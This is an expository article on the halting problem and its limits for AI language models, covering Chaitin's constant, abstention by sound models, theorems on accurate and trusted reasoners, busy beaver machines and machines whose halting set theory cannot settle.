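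The two results are compatible because Calude and Stay measure a different probability. They pick a program at random and separately draw a running time from a computable probability distribution that they postulate. Any such distribution makes very late times improbable, so the chance of picking a time after T is small, whatever the program does. To support this assumption, they prove that the times at which an N-bit program can stop become sparser after about 2²ᴺ steps, but many programs could still stop at those few times. They also say that the probability depends on the choice of machine, and that the computations needed for most interesting conjectures are hopelessly long.

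### Questions drawn from a distribution

How often a model fails in use depends on what people ask it. Suzuki and colleagues therefore give each prompt a probability and add up the probabilities of all prompts on which the model's reply is unacceptable. They prove that one training method can bring this total below any chosen level, for any distribution of prompts and any choice of acceptable replies, as long as every prompt has at least one. The method needs enough training examples, each containing an acceptable reply and drawn independently from the same distribution as the later prompts. To work out in advance how many examples are enough, the trainer needs to know how quickly prompts become rare as their length increases.

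The proof uses a program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every prompt and reply from the training data and returns an empty text for any other prompt. This works because every distribution over texts puts nearly all of its probability on finitely many of them. Suppose one prompt has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. A table of the first seven prompts covers more than 99% of what people ask. The program may fail on all of the infinitely many other prompts, but their total probability is less than 1%.

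Suzuki and colleagues prove that a certain number of examples is sufficient for memorizing. With an alphabet of 100 characters and prompts of up to 20 characters, that number is more than 10⁴². They also prove a lower bound of a similar exponential form, which holds for every training method if nothing is known about the structure of the truth. They don't conclude that real models need this much data, since natural language has structure that a model can use.

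The theorem covers halting questions because it doesn't require the truth to be computable. It is consistent with the results for optimal languages because those keep the model fixed while the programs get longer, whereas Suzuki and colleagues fix the distribution of prompts first and then let the training data grow. The Rote Memorizer wouldn't give false answers to halting questions, since all its failures are empty replies.

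The training answers are hard to get because no program can find all the correct labels. A trainer could leave out the programs whose halting nobody can settle, but then the examples would not come from the same distribution as users' questions, and the theorem would no longer apply. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the data or the algorithm is to blame rather than the diagonal argument. This distinction is less clear for halting questions, because undecidability prevents any program from producing all the data.

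### Prompts of bounded length

Real models read only prompts of limited length, so each model can receive only finitely many questions. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window (the longest text it can take in) of a million tokens has 10⁵'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible full-length prompts. A table of correct answers exists for any finite set of questions, so Turing's theorem doesn't rule out a model that is right about every halting question it can read.

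This is true, but nobody could store such a table in full. Even for programs of up to 300 bits, it would have about 4 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. However, every row can be reconstructed from the number H₃₀₀, which takes up at most 301 bits, or about 38 bytes. Gregory Chaitin found a single number from which the tables for all lengths can be reconstructed.

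### Chaitin's constant

Chaitin's constant, written Ω, is the probability that a program halts if a fair coin determines each of its bits. The definition requires a universal machine on which no halting program is the beginning of another. The coin flips then produce a given program p of |p| bits with probability 2^(−|p|), and Ω is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that halt. The value of Ω depends on the machine.

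A toy machine shows how the digits of Ω settle halting questions. It has only four programs.

| Program | Behaviour | Contribution to Ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | halts | 1/2 |
| 10 | runs forever | none |
| 110 | halts | 1/8 |
| 111 | runs forever | none |

Here Ω is 5/8, or 0.101 in binary. Suppose we know these three digits but not the middle column. We run all four programs in turns and add up the probabilities of those that stop. After 0 and 110 have stopped, the total is 5/8. If 10 or 111 stopped later, it would add at least 1/8 and the total would exceed Ω, so neither of them ever stops.

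On a universal machine the digits of Ω go on forever, but the method is the same. Let w be the number given by the first n bits of Ω. We run all programs in turns until the total reaches w. Any program of at most n bits that halted after that would add at least 2⁻ⁿ, taking the total above Ω. The first n bits therefore determine which programs of up to n bits halt, as Calude, Dinneen and Shu explain in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*. They also note that the time this takes grows faster than any computable function of n, so no computable token limit would be long enough for every n.

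Calude and colleagues computed the first 64 bits of Ω for one particular machine by running programs of up to 84 bits and proving that longer ones could not change the result. But if the arithmetic theorems that follow from the usual axioms of set theory are true, those axioms determine only finitely many bits of Ω for any universal machine. Robert Solovay found a machine for which they determine none.

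A training procedure is a program, and together with its data it has some length L in bits. Chaitin proved that no program much shorter than n bits can output the first n bits of Ω. Training can therefore produce at most about L correct bits of Ω, however long it runs, and more bits would require more code or more data.

Training could still produce the right bits by luck, but a random guess at 100 bits succeeds only about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and no general test would confirm the success. If the guess is too low, the running total eventually exceeds it by more than 2⁻ⁿ, which exposes the mistake. A model that relied on such a guess would wrongly classify some programs as running forever. If the guess is too high, the total never reaches it, but an observer can't distinguish this from a total that will reach it later. A model that relied on this guess would wait forever, or abstain when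 it reached its token limit.

### How much a model can hold

Suppose a model and its wrapper take up L bits and correctly answer whether each program of up to n bits halts. Counting the "halts" answers gives Hₙ, the number of these programs that halt, which Bédard calls "Ω's little cousin" in an exercise. Hₙ contains about n bits of information, so n can be at most L plus a constant that depends on the programming language.

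Under this limit, a large model has enough room to be right about every program that fits in its window. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes. If a token averages four one-byte characters, a window of a million tokens holds 4 megabytes, or 32 million bits. The weights could store the first 32 million bits of Ω 50,000 times over. The obstacles are finding those bits and decoding them in a reasonable time.

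### The length of the contrary program

If the contrary program C contained the weights of the model above, it would be at least 200 gigabytes long, about 50,000 times as long as the window. The question on which the proof shows that M fails would therefore never fit in M's window. A contrary program could leave out the weights and retrain M from scratch, but then it would have to contain the training data, which for large language models usually take up even more space.

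This agrees with the limit from Hₙ. A model of L bits might be right about all programs shorter than itself, but it must fail on some program slightly longer than itself, such as its own contrary program.

A contrary program is much shorter if it doesn't have to be self-contained. A ten-line script can load M's weights from a disk, ask M whether the script halts, and do the opposite of what M predicts. The script fits easily into the context window. If the weights file never changes and the computer has enough memory, M must either answer wrongly or abstain, as with C.

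It can also be hard to decide whether a short program halts even when the program doesn't refer to any model. Calude and Stay report that, on one natural universal machine, a program that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false takes 3,484 bits, less than half a kilobyte.

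## What a model that never answers wrongly must leave unanswered

A model that replies "I don't know" to every question is sound, meaning that it never gives a false definite answer, but it is useless. Imamura therefore asks how much a sound model can answer, and says that a system covers a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to each of them. No total sound model covers all halting questions, since it would then be a decider, but it can still cover many. For example, the earlier system answers "halts" if a program stops within a million steps and otherwise abstains. It could also answer "runs forever" when a program returns to exactly the same state as before, since such a program repeats itself endlessly.

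### Gaps on both sides

Let M be a total, sound model. By the finite-table argument, M abstains on infinitely many halting questions. We might hope that nearly all of these concern programs that run forever, since no run can settle those. (Here and below, "program" includes the program's input, if it has one.)

Suppose M abstained on only finitely many programs that halt. We could list those programs in a table and check it before running M. The combined system would answer "halts" for every program that halts, so any remaining "I don't know" would be for a program that runs forever. Replacing each remaining "I don't know" with "runs forever" would give a halting decider, which is impossible. The same argument works with the two answers swapped. So M abstains on infinitely many programs that halt and on infinitely many that run forever. A user therefore can't infer from a sound model's "I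 don't know" that the program runs forever.

Any total sound model M can be extended to answer more questions correctly, so no such model is the best one. The simplest extension stores the true answer to one question on which M abstains. A rule can also add infinitely many answers at once. For example, M abstains on all the padded contrary programs C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on, so they all halt, and M stays sound if we add a rule that answers "halts" for each.

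Two sound models can also be combined into one that answers every question either of them answers. The combined model runs both and returns a definite answer if either gives one. The two never contradict each other, because all their definite answers are true. No halting question goes unanswered by every sound model, because for each question there is a sound model that stores its answer and abstains on everything else.

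### Programs that print 0 and programs that print 1

Imamura's main result implies that a model that never answers wrongly must leave some questions unanswered, even if we only require it to answer those that running the program would settle. So programs that run forever are not the only reason for the gaps, even though running them confirms nothing.

Consider the programs that stop and print 0, and the programs that stop and print 1. We ask a model which digit a given program prints, with these requirements:

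| What the program does | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| stops and prints 0 | "0" |
| stops and prints 1 | "1" |
| anything else, such as running forever | any reply, including "I don't know" |

Suppose a total model M meets them. Then we can write this program:

```
program E, with input p:
    answer = M("Which digit does program p print when run on input p?")
    if answer is "0":
        print 1 and stop
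    else:
        print 0 and stop
```

When E runs on its own text, M always replies, so E always stops and prints a digit. If M replies "0", E prints 1, and M's answer is false. If M replies "1" or "I don't know", E prints 0, so the only acceptable reply was "0". M fails in every case, so no total model meets the requirements.

Running E is enough to find out what it prints, and the same is true of every program in the first two rows of the table. The difficulty comes from the third row. M must reply to every program within a finite time, including programs that never stop, and no method can always tell these from programs that will print a digit much later. Whenever M gives up on a program, that program might be one that would have printed 0 later.

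Imamura describes this in terms of separation. A set separates two families if it contains every member of the first and no member of the second. If M met the requirements, the set of programs for which it replies "0" would separate the programs that print 0 from those that print 1. This set would have a decider, because a program could run M and check whether the reply is "0". Two families are computably inseparable if no set with a decider separates them, and the argument about E proves that these two families are. No total sound system can cover both families of a computably inseparable pair. Imamura presents this as a way of describing the trade-off between false answers and coverage, not as a new theorem of computability theory.

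A total sound model must leave infinitely many programs that print 0 unanswered, and infinitely many that print 1. Suppose it left only finitely many of the programs that print 0 unanswered. We could store those in a table, answer "0" for them, and change every other reply except "0" to "1". The resulting model would answer correctly for every program that prints 0 or 1, which no total model can do. The same reasoning applies to programs that print 1.

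Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, calls this task the Consistent Guessing Problem in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. No machine can solve it, but Aaronson asked whether it is still easier than deciding halting. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* (Taylor, 2024) proves that it is, following earlier work by Andrew Drucker. The paper shows that no program can reliably solve the halting problem by consulting a device that always meets the requirements in the table, if the program has to work with every such device. A total sound model therefore fails even at a task that is strictly easier than deciding halting.

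### Provable and refutable sentences

Imamura's own example comes from logic and uses a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence is provable if the axioms prove it, and refutable if they prove its negation. No total system can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, however it answers the rest. This rules out a model that a user might reasonably want, one that also answers "I don't know" to every other sentence. The result holds for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list and which contains enough arithmetic.

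No model can answer every provable or refutable sentence correctly. If program p stops and prints 0, a record of its run proves the sentence "program p stops and prints 0". If p stops and prints 1, the record refutes that sentence. A model that answered all provable and refutable sentences correctly could therefore tell the programs that print 0 from those that print 1, which we have just ruled out.

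Aaronson uses the same connection to prove an incompleteness theorem. If a consistent theory of this kind proved or refuted every sentence, a program could search the theory's proofs until it found one that proved or refuted "program p stops and prints 0". The search would always end, and its answers would meet the requirements in the table. Since no program can do that, the theory must leave some sentence unsettled. Barkley Rosser proved this in 1936, improving on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem. The familiar proof from the halting problem needs the stronger assumption that everything the theory proves is true.

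This limit does not apply to all of mathematics. An algorithm can decide every statement in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, and in the elementary theory of the real numbers. A model could in principle answer every question in these theories correctly. Imamura adds that we cannot infer from this whether a deployed language model will do so.

### Systems that may never reply

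The limits so far apply to total systems, which always halt. A system that may run forever can predict the output of every program that prints 0 or 1, without ever being wrong, by running the program and repeating the digit. It can also settle every sentence that can be proved or refuted by searching through all proofs. It never replies to the remaining questions.

Halting questions are harder for such a system. It can answer correctly for every program that halts, again by running it, but not for every program that runs forever. If it could, we could use it to list exactly the programs that run forever, which no program can do.

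Imamura proves that the limit returns for more complicated pairs of families. One example uses programs that show a 0 or a 1 on a display and may change it at any time. We ask which digit the display eventually settles on, and require a correct answer whenever it does settle. Suppose a system M, which may run forever, meets this requirement. The following program refutes it:

```
program S, with input p:
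    show 0
    answer = M("Which digit does program p settle on when run on input p?")
    if answer is "0":
        show 1
    leave the display unchanged forever
```

Suppose S runs on its own text. If M never replies, the display shows 0 forever, so M has failed to give the right answer. If M replies "0", the display settles on 1. If M replies "1" or "I don't know", the display settles on 0. M therefore fails however long it runs.

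| Questions to cover | Total sound system | Sound system that may run forever |
|---|---|---|
| All programs that halt | impossible | possible |
| All programs that run forever | impossible | impossible |
| All programs that stop and print 0 or 1 | impossible | possible |
| All displays that settle on 0 or 1 | impossible | impossible |

### A contrary program that loops on "I don't know"

The original contrary program C stops when M abstains. We can also write one that loops in that case:

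```
program L, with input p:
    answer = M("Does program p halt when run on input p?")
    if answer is "runs forever":
        stop
    else:
        loop forever
```

| M's reply about L run on L | What L then does | The reply was |
|---|---|---|
| "halts" | loops forever | wrong |
| "runs forever" | stops | wrong |
| "I don't know" | loops forever | an abstention; the true answer was "runs forever" |

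A sound M must abstain on L, as it must on C, although L runs forever and C stops. Anyone who trusts M to be sound can work out what L does without running anything. L stops only if M replies "runs forever". That reply would be false, and M never gives false answers, so L never stops. M can't give this answer, even if its training data includes the whole argument, because L would stop as soon as M gave it.

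Such a program could arise by accident. Suppose a developer writes a script that waits for a job to finish and asks a model once a minute, "Will this script ever finish?" If the model answers no, the script exits. Otherwise it keeps waiting. If the job hangs, answering no would make the script exit, so the answer would be wrong. A sound model therefore never answers no, and the script runs forever.

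The argument applies only to the exact wording of the question that L uses. M could abstain when L asks in English and correctly answer "runs forever" when a user asks in French. But a longer version of L could go through every wording that a given program recognises as the same question, and stop if M replies "runs forever" to any of them. A sound M would then have to withhold the true answer for all of them.

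### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turn the observation about L into a theorem. It uses three definitions.

- A system is accurate if it is sound. If it samples its answers, every definite answer it gives with a probability above zero must be correct.
- A group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
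- A system is a human-level reasoner if it can solve, with a probability above zero, every question for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem states that an accurate system that some group trusts can't be a human-level reasoner. The program L is enough to prove this for halting questions, because people who trust M can prove that L runs forever, but M can never give that answer.

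The paper's main example concerns a slightly different question, whether a program halts on every input. If M is total and gives fixed replies, a variant of C is enough. This variant loops if M answers that the variant halts on every input, and stops otherwise. Panigrahy and Sharan also want to include systems that sample their replies or may never finish, so their "Gödel program", G, doesn't run M. Its inputs are a program P and a text T, which is supposed to be a complete record of a run of M on P.

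```
program G, with inputs P and T:
    if T is not a valid record of M considering P:
        stop
    if T ends with M saying that P halts on every input:
        run P on the inputs P and T
        print "Not", followed by whatever P printed
    stop
```

If M is accurate, G halts on every input, because checking a finished record takes finitely many steps and G runs P only when M has correctly answered that P always halts. But M can't answer that G always halts. If it did, there would be a record T of that answer, and we could give G its own text and T as inputs. The record would pass G's check, so G would run itself on the same two inputs and print "Not" in front of its own output. No finite text is equal to itself with an extra word in front, so G would never finish, and M's answer would be false. Panigrahy and Sharan state as a lemma that M can never give this answer about G, whether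 or not M is accurate. The lemma does need accuracy, because an inaccurate M could give the answer and be wrong. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes accuracy.

The theorem also applies to properties other than halting. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that every property of a program's behavior, rather than its text, is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. Panigrahy and Sharan prove their result for the same class of properties, provided that M is total and that running M doesn't by itself give a program the property. One such property is ever entering a state that someone has listed as harmful. The program that defeats M runs M on the question of whether the program itself has the property. It then behaves like a program without the property if M answers yes, and like a program with it otherwise.

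Halting questions also have a version with a time limit, which asks whether a program stops within T steps. Every such question is decidable, because anyone can run the program for T steps and see. The program that defeats M runs M on this question about itself, stops if M replies "not within T steps", and loops otherwise. If M is accurate, the program doesn't stop within T steps, which can be proved in a few lines. But if M gave this answer after t steps, the program would stop after about t + c steps, where c is a small constant, and the answer would be false if that total were at most T. M must therefore abstain or take almost T steps, roughly as long as running the program would take. At a billion steps per second, a limit of 10¹⁸ steps is more than 30 years. This obstacle remains even though real models receive only finitely many questions, because it concerns the time needed to answer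 a single question.

Panigrahy and Sharan's definitions are strict, which limits what the theorem implies about language models. A model that samples in the usual way gives every possible token some probability above zero, so it occasionally gives false answers and doesn't count as accurate. It would need a wrapper that blocks unlikely answers, and even then its likely answers could be wrong. A system also fails the definition of human-level reasoning if it misses a single question that some human can provably solve, and every individual human would fail it too. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

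### Calibrated probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a weaker requirement, which allows M to be wrong occasionally as long as its probabilities are reasonable. Here the programs can use randomness, so each halts with some probability. They call a system calibrated if it meets two conditions for every program. If it outputs "halts" with a probability p above zero, the program's probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The same must hold for "does not halt" and the probability of not halting. The definition places no condition on an answer that the system never gives.

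The program that defeats a total, calibrated M repeatedly queries M about whether the program itself halts, while also tossing a fair coin. It continues until the results show, with 99% confidence, whether M answers "halts" more or less often than the coin lands heads. The program then loops forever if M answers "halts" more often, and halts if M answers it less often.

| Probability p that M says "halts" | Probability that the program halts | Is M calibrated? |
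|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | at most 0.01 | no |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1, because the comparison usually never ends | no |
| between 0 and 0.5 | at least 0.99 | no |
| 0 | at least 0.99 | yes, as far as "halts" is concerned |

Only the bottom row is possible for a calibrated system, so M never answers "halts" about a program that halts at least 99% of the time. Panigrahy and Sharan's proof doesn't establish their conclusion that M abstains with certainty, because M could answer "does not halt" in up to a quarter of its replies. That rate is within 0.25 of the true probability of not halting, which is between 0 and 0.01. Their conclusion about human-level reasoning still follows, because M never gives the answer that people who trust M can prove to be very likely.

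Panigrahy and Sharan require a match for every single program, which is stricter than what forecasters usually mean by calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain, which is an average over many forecasts. Calibration on average is much easier to achieve. If 80% of the programs that users ask about halt, a model that always gives an 80% chance of halting is calibrated on average, though not very informative. The theorem doesn't rule out such models.

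### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The theorem resembles the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that Gödel's theorem refutes the view that the mind is a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose has defended similar arguments since 1989. For any consistent machine that proves theorems about arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a sentence that the machine can't prove. Lucas claimed that a human can see that this sentence is true and can therefore do something the machine can't.

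Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it. Raatikainen, one of the critics, traces the criticism back to Gödel and Turing. The usual objection is that the human knows only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To go further, the human would have to know that the machine is consistent, and nobody may know that about a complicated machine. Lucas could reply that he knows his own reasoning is consistent, but people often contradict themselves. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines*, writes that the argument begs the question and even implies that Lucas is inconsistent.

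Another objection to Lucas's argument is the "Whiteley sentence", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists as standard. One common version is "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. This doesn't show that other people are better at reasoning than Lucas. Likewise, M's inability to answer the question about L doesn't show that humans are better at reasoning than M.

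Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from the Lucas–Penrose argument that humans can outdo every machine. They claim only that an accurate system that people trust must fail on some questions those people can solve. The theorem assumes that the system is accurate, so the usual objection to the Lucas–Penrose argument doesn't refute it, though it does affect what the theorem means.

The people in the theorem need only assume, not know, that M is accurate, perhaps because of a proof or because M has passed many tests. If they are mistaken, M may have replied "runs forever" about L, in which case L stops and their "proof" that it never stops has a false conclusion. Without the assumption, they can prove only that if M never gives a false answer, L runs forever. M can print this conditional statement too, as an explanation, and still answer "I don't know", because L reacts only to the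 answer "runs forever". The humans conclude more than M only because they are willing to assume that M never gives a false answer.

For L, they don't need to trust M if M is total and its replies are fixed, because they can run M and read its reply, as with C. Trust matters more when M may never reply, since waiting can't confirm that it never will. It also matters for the Gödel program G, because nobody can check all of its infinitely many possible inputs.

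If M also assumed its own accuracy, and reasoning from this led it to answer "runs forever" about L, both the answer and the assumption would be false. For systems that answer by proving theorems, this is related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

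*Godel second incompleteness theorem by Turing machines*, an article on a personal website, proves this with a program much like L. The program searches all proofs in a theory T for a proof that the program itself runs forever, and stops if it finds one. If it stopped, T would be inconsistent, because T would prove both that the program runs forever and, from the record of the run, that it stops. This argument can be formalized in T, so if T could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that the program runs forever. The search would then find that proof and stop, and T would be inconsistent.

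### Adding the missing answer

Once people have worked out that L runs forever, they can add this answer to M to make a new model, M₁. M₁ is still sound, because L contains the old M, which still abstains, so L still runs forever. But like the repaired models earlier, M₁ has its own contrary program, L₁. Panigrahy and Sharan describe this regress and conclude that extending the system only moves the problem one step further.

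The same thing happens with axioms. In *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, Aaronson considers a program that goes through all the proofs in a theory F and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If F is consistent, the program runs forever, but F can't prove this. If we add the axiom that F is consistent, the stronger theory can prove that the program runs forever. But it can't prove that the same kind of search through its own proofs runs forever, so it needs another axiom, and so on.

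In his doctoral thesis, Turing studied continuing this process beyond all the finite stages. He found that for every program that runs forever, some extended theory proves that it does. This doesn't give a way to decide halting, because there are many ways to continue the process, and choosing the right one can require already knowing whether the program halts.

People who keep adding answers are always one step ahead of the latest model, but this doesn't require the advantage that Lucas claimed for the human mind. The additions follow a simple rule, so a program could recognise L, L₁, L₂ and so on, and answer "runs forever" for all of them without human help.

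## Deciding when to give up on a particular program

A total, sound model must abstain on infinitely many halting questions. But users ask about one program at a time, so the model has to decide whether to abstain on that particular program. Four programs show how much the cases differ.

| Program | What people know about it | A reply that a model can defend |
|---|---|---|
| Program A, which counts down from ten | It halts, as anyone can check in seconds | "Halts" |
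| The five-state busy beaver champion | It halts after 47,176,870 steps | "Halts" |
| Antihydra, a six-state machine | Nobody has a proof either way | "I don't know, but it very probably runs forever" |
| A 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory | It runs forever if set theory is consistent, but set theory can't prove this | "Runs forever, if set theory is consistent" |

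### The five-state champion and the right time limit

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a small Turing machine can run before it halts. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and the symbols 0 and 1 takes before halting, if it starts on a tape full of zeros. Machines that run forever don't count. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. The machine that takes this many steps has only ten instructions:

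| State | If the head reads 0 | If the head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | write 1, move right, halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

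Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989. Running it shows that it halts, but it took until 2024 to prove that no other five-state machine halts after more steps. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) checked every step.

Suppose a model has a tool that runs this machine for 10 million steps and then gives up. The model can truthfully report that the machine did not halt within 10 million steps, but it would be wrong to say that the machine runs forever, because it halts 37,176,870 steps later. A limit of 47,176,870 steps would have been enough. The blog post *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* explains that every five-state machine that starts on a blank tape and runs for more than 47,176,870 steps runs forever. We therefore have a decider for all such machines, which runs the machine for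 that many steps and answers "runs forever" if it has not halted.

Knowing S(n) would let a program decide whether any machine with n states halts, so no program can compute S(n) for every n. No program can compute an upper bound on S(n) for every n either, because running each machine up to that bound would also decide halting. Whatever computable rule a developer uses to increase the time limit with program length, some programs will still halt after the limit.

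With six states, running the machines to see whether they halt is already hopeless. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the volunteers who settled the five-state case, lists a machine from June 2025 that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps. Here 10↑↑n means a tower of n tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The height of the tower in this bound is itself a tower, whose height is a third tower of about eight tens. Nobody could finish running this machine. People know that it halts only because they have proved rules that skip over enormous numbers of steps at once, so the answer "halts" can need a proof too.

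### Antihydra

On 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines were still unsettled, counting equivalent machines once. One of them is Antihydra, which volunteers isolated in June 2024. The following program halts exactly if Antihydra does:

```
program Antihydra:
    h = 8
    c = 0
    while c is not -1:
        if h is even:
            c = c + 2
        else:
            c = c - 1
        h = h + (half of h, rounded down)
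    stop
```

The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, and only 27 is odd, so c is 9 after six rounds. The program stops if the odd values ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* still listed the question as unsolved in late October 2026. According to that page, the simulation has reached 2³⁸ rounds, or about 275 billion, and c has passed 2³⁷.

We can estimate the chance of a halt by pretending that a fair coin decides whether h is even. Then c goes up by 2 or down by 1 with equal probability. If P(c) is the probability of ever reaching −1 from c, then

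P(c) = ½ P(c + 2) + ½ P(c − 1), with P(−1) = 1.

Trying P(c) = x^(c+1) gives x³ − 2x + 1 = 0. The root between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At the start, where c = 0, the program would therefore have a 62% chance of halting. From c = 2³⁷, the chance would have more than 28 billion zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

This is strong evidence that Antihydra runs forever, but it isn't a proof, because each value of h is determined by the one before, not by a coin flip, and nobody has ruled out that odd values dominate much later. The question resembles an old, unsolved problem that Kurt Mahler posed about the powers of 3/2. Brubaker writes in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* that an answer seems to be beyond every known mathematical technique. Google DeepMind has stated the problem in a formal language for computer-checked proofs and leaves the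 answer blank because there is no consensus.

A model that answers only "I don't know" leaves out the estimate of how likely the program is to halt. The volunteers sort most of the comparable machines into those that almost certainly run forever, like Antihydra, and those that almost certainly halt, but they put one machine's chance of halting at only 2 in 5. A model can abstain on all of these and still tell the user which outcome the evidence supports.

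Understanding a program completely may not be enough to settle whether it halts. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built around Gemini. The system looked for patterns in the runs of six-state machines, guessed rules that summarise many steps at once, and proved the rules in Lean. It succeeded for 11 previously undocumented machines. The rules describe exactly what each machine does, but whether any of the 11 halts is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* uses the term "cryptids" for machines like these, whose behaviour is described by a simple rule that leads to a hard open problem.

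A question can also stop being open after a model's training has ended. This may have happened in November to the question of whether a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis ever halts. Even then, it can be unclear whether the question is settled. A month after the proof was announced, The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reported that experts were still trying to make sense of it.

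### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Nobody knows whether a proof about Antihydra exists. For some other machines, we know that no proof exists from the usual axioms of mathematics, provided that those axioms are consistent. The axioms are called ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel), or ZFC if they include the axiom of choice. Adding that axiom doesn't change which machines can be proved to run forever. The simplest design uses the program from the previous section to go through all proofs in ZF and stop if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF can't prove that it does. ZF can't prove that the machine halts either, unless ZF proves false statements about whole numbers.

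*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit machine of this kind, with 7,910 states. The machine used a different design, based on a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman. The abstract assumes only that ZFC is consistent, but Aaronson later said in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on* that the result needed the consistency of a stronger system. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* adds that Friedman never published a proof of the fact the result relies on. Later machines avoid this problem by searching directly for a contradiction, and they are much smaller.

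| States | Date | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

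People used language models to write computer-checked proofs for the last three. If ZF proves only true statements about whole numbers, it can't determine S(215). It can determine S(5), since the proof for five states can be carried out in ZF. ZF first fails at some n between 6 and 215, and Aaronson has conjectured that this n is at most 20.

Quanta Magazine (2025) writes of the halting problem that "in some cases, no method will work". For a single machine, this can only mean that a particular list of axioms doesn't settle whether it halts. Adding the axiom that ZF is consistent, for example, settles whether the 215-state machine halts.

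A model can safely answer "runs forever, if ZF is consistent" about this machine. "I don't know" would also be sound, but it seems too cautious for a model that gives definite answers elsewhere based on ZF proofs. If ZF were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, true or false, and those other answers would lose their support too. Such a model therefore takes on little extra risk by answering "runs forever" without the condition.

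### No program can list the questions to refuse

Somebody designed the 215-state machine so that ZF could not settle whether it halts. A model would need another method for programs whose origins don't reveal this. A developer might want the model to abstain exactly when the accepted axioms leave the question open, but no program can recognise all these cases.

Let T be a theory such as ZF. We assume that a program can list T's axioms, that everything T proves about halting is true, and that T is strong enough to confirm any finite run. Let U be the set of programs p for which T proves neither "p halts" nor "p runs forever".

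Every program in U runs forever. If p halted after t steps, the record of those t steps would give a proof in T that p halts, so p would not be in U.

Now suppose some program could list exactly the members of U. Then we could write this:

```
program F, with input p:
    for k = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        if proof number k in T proves "p halts":
            return "halts"
        if proof number k in T proves "p runs forever":
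            return "runs forever"
        if entry number k in the list of U is p:
            return "runs forever"
```

Either T settles whether p halts or p is in U, so F always finishes. Its answer is right in the first two cases because T proves only true statements about halting, and in the third because every program in U runs forever. F would then decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So U is not computably enumerable, and no perfect filter for refusals exists.

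The proof also shows that such a filter would give no reason to refuse. Anyone who trusts T and learns that p is in U can conclude that p runs forever. The 215-state machine is one such program.

The questions that T settles are computably enumerable, since a program can go through all the proofs. A model can therefore confirm that a question is answerable by finding the answer, but it has no general way to confirm that more searching is pointless. Imperfect filters are easy to build. One filter could list infinitely many members of U by padding the 215-state machine with useless states. Another could refuse every question that a proof search hasn't settled within an hour, but it would refuse many questions that a longer search would answer, along with all of U.

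For the same reason, no filter can always tell which of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose a checker always stopped and correctly determined whether a forced-answer model M's answer was right. We could keep the answers that pass and reverse the others, which would again give us a halting decider.

### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

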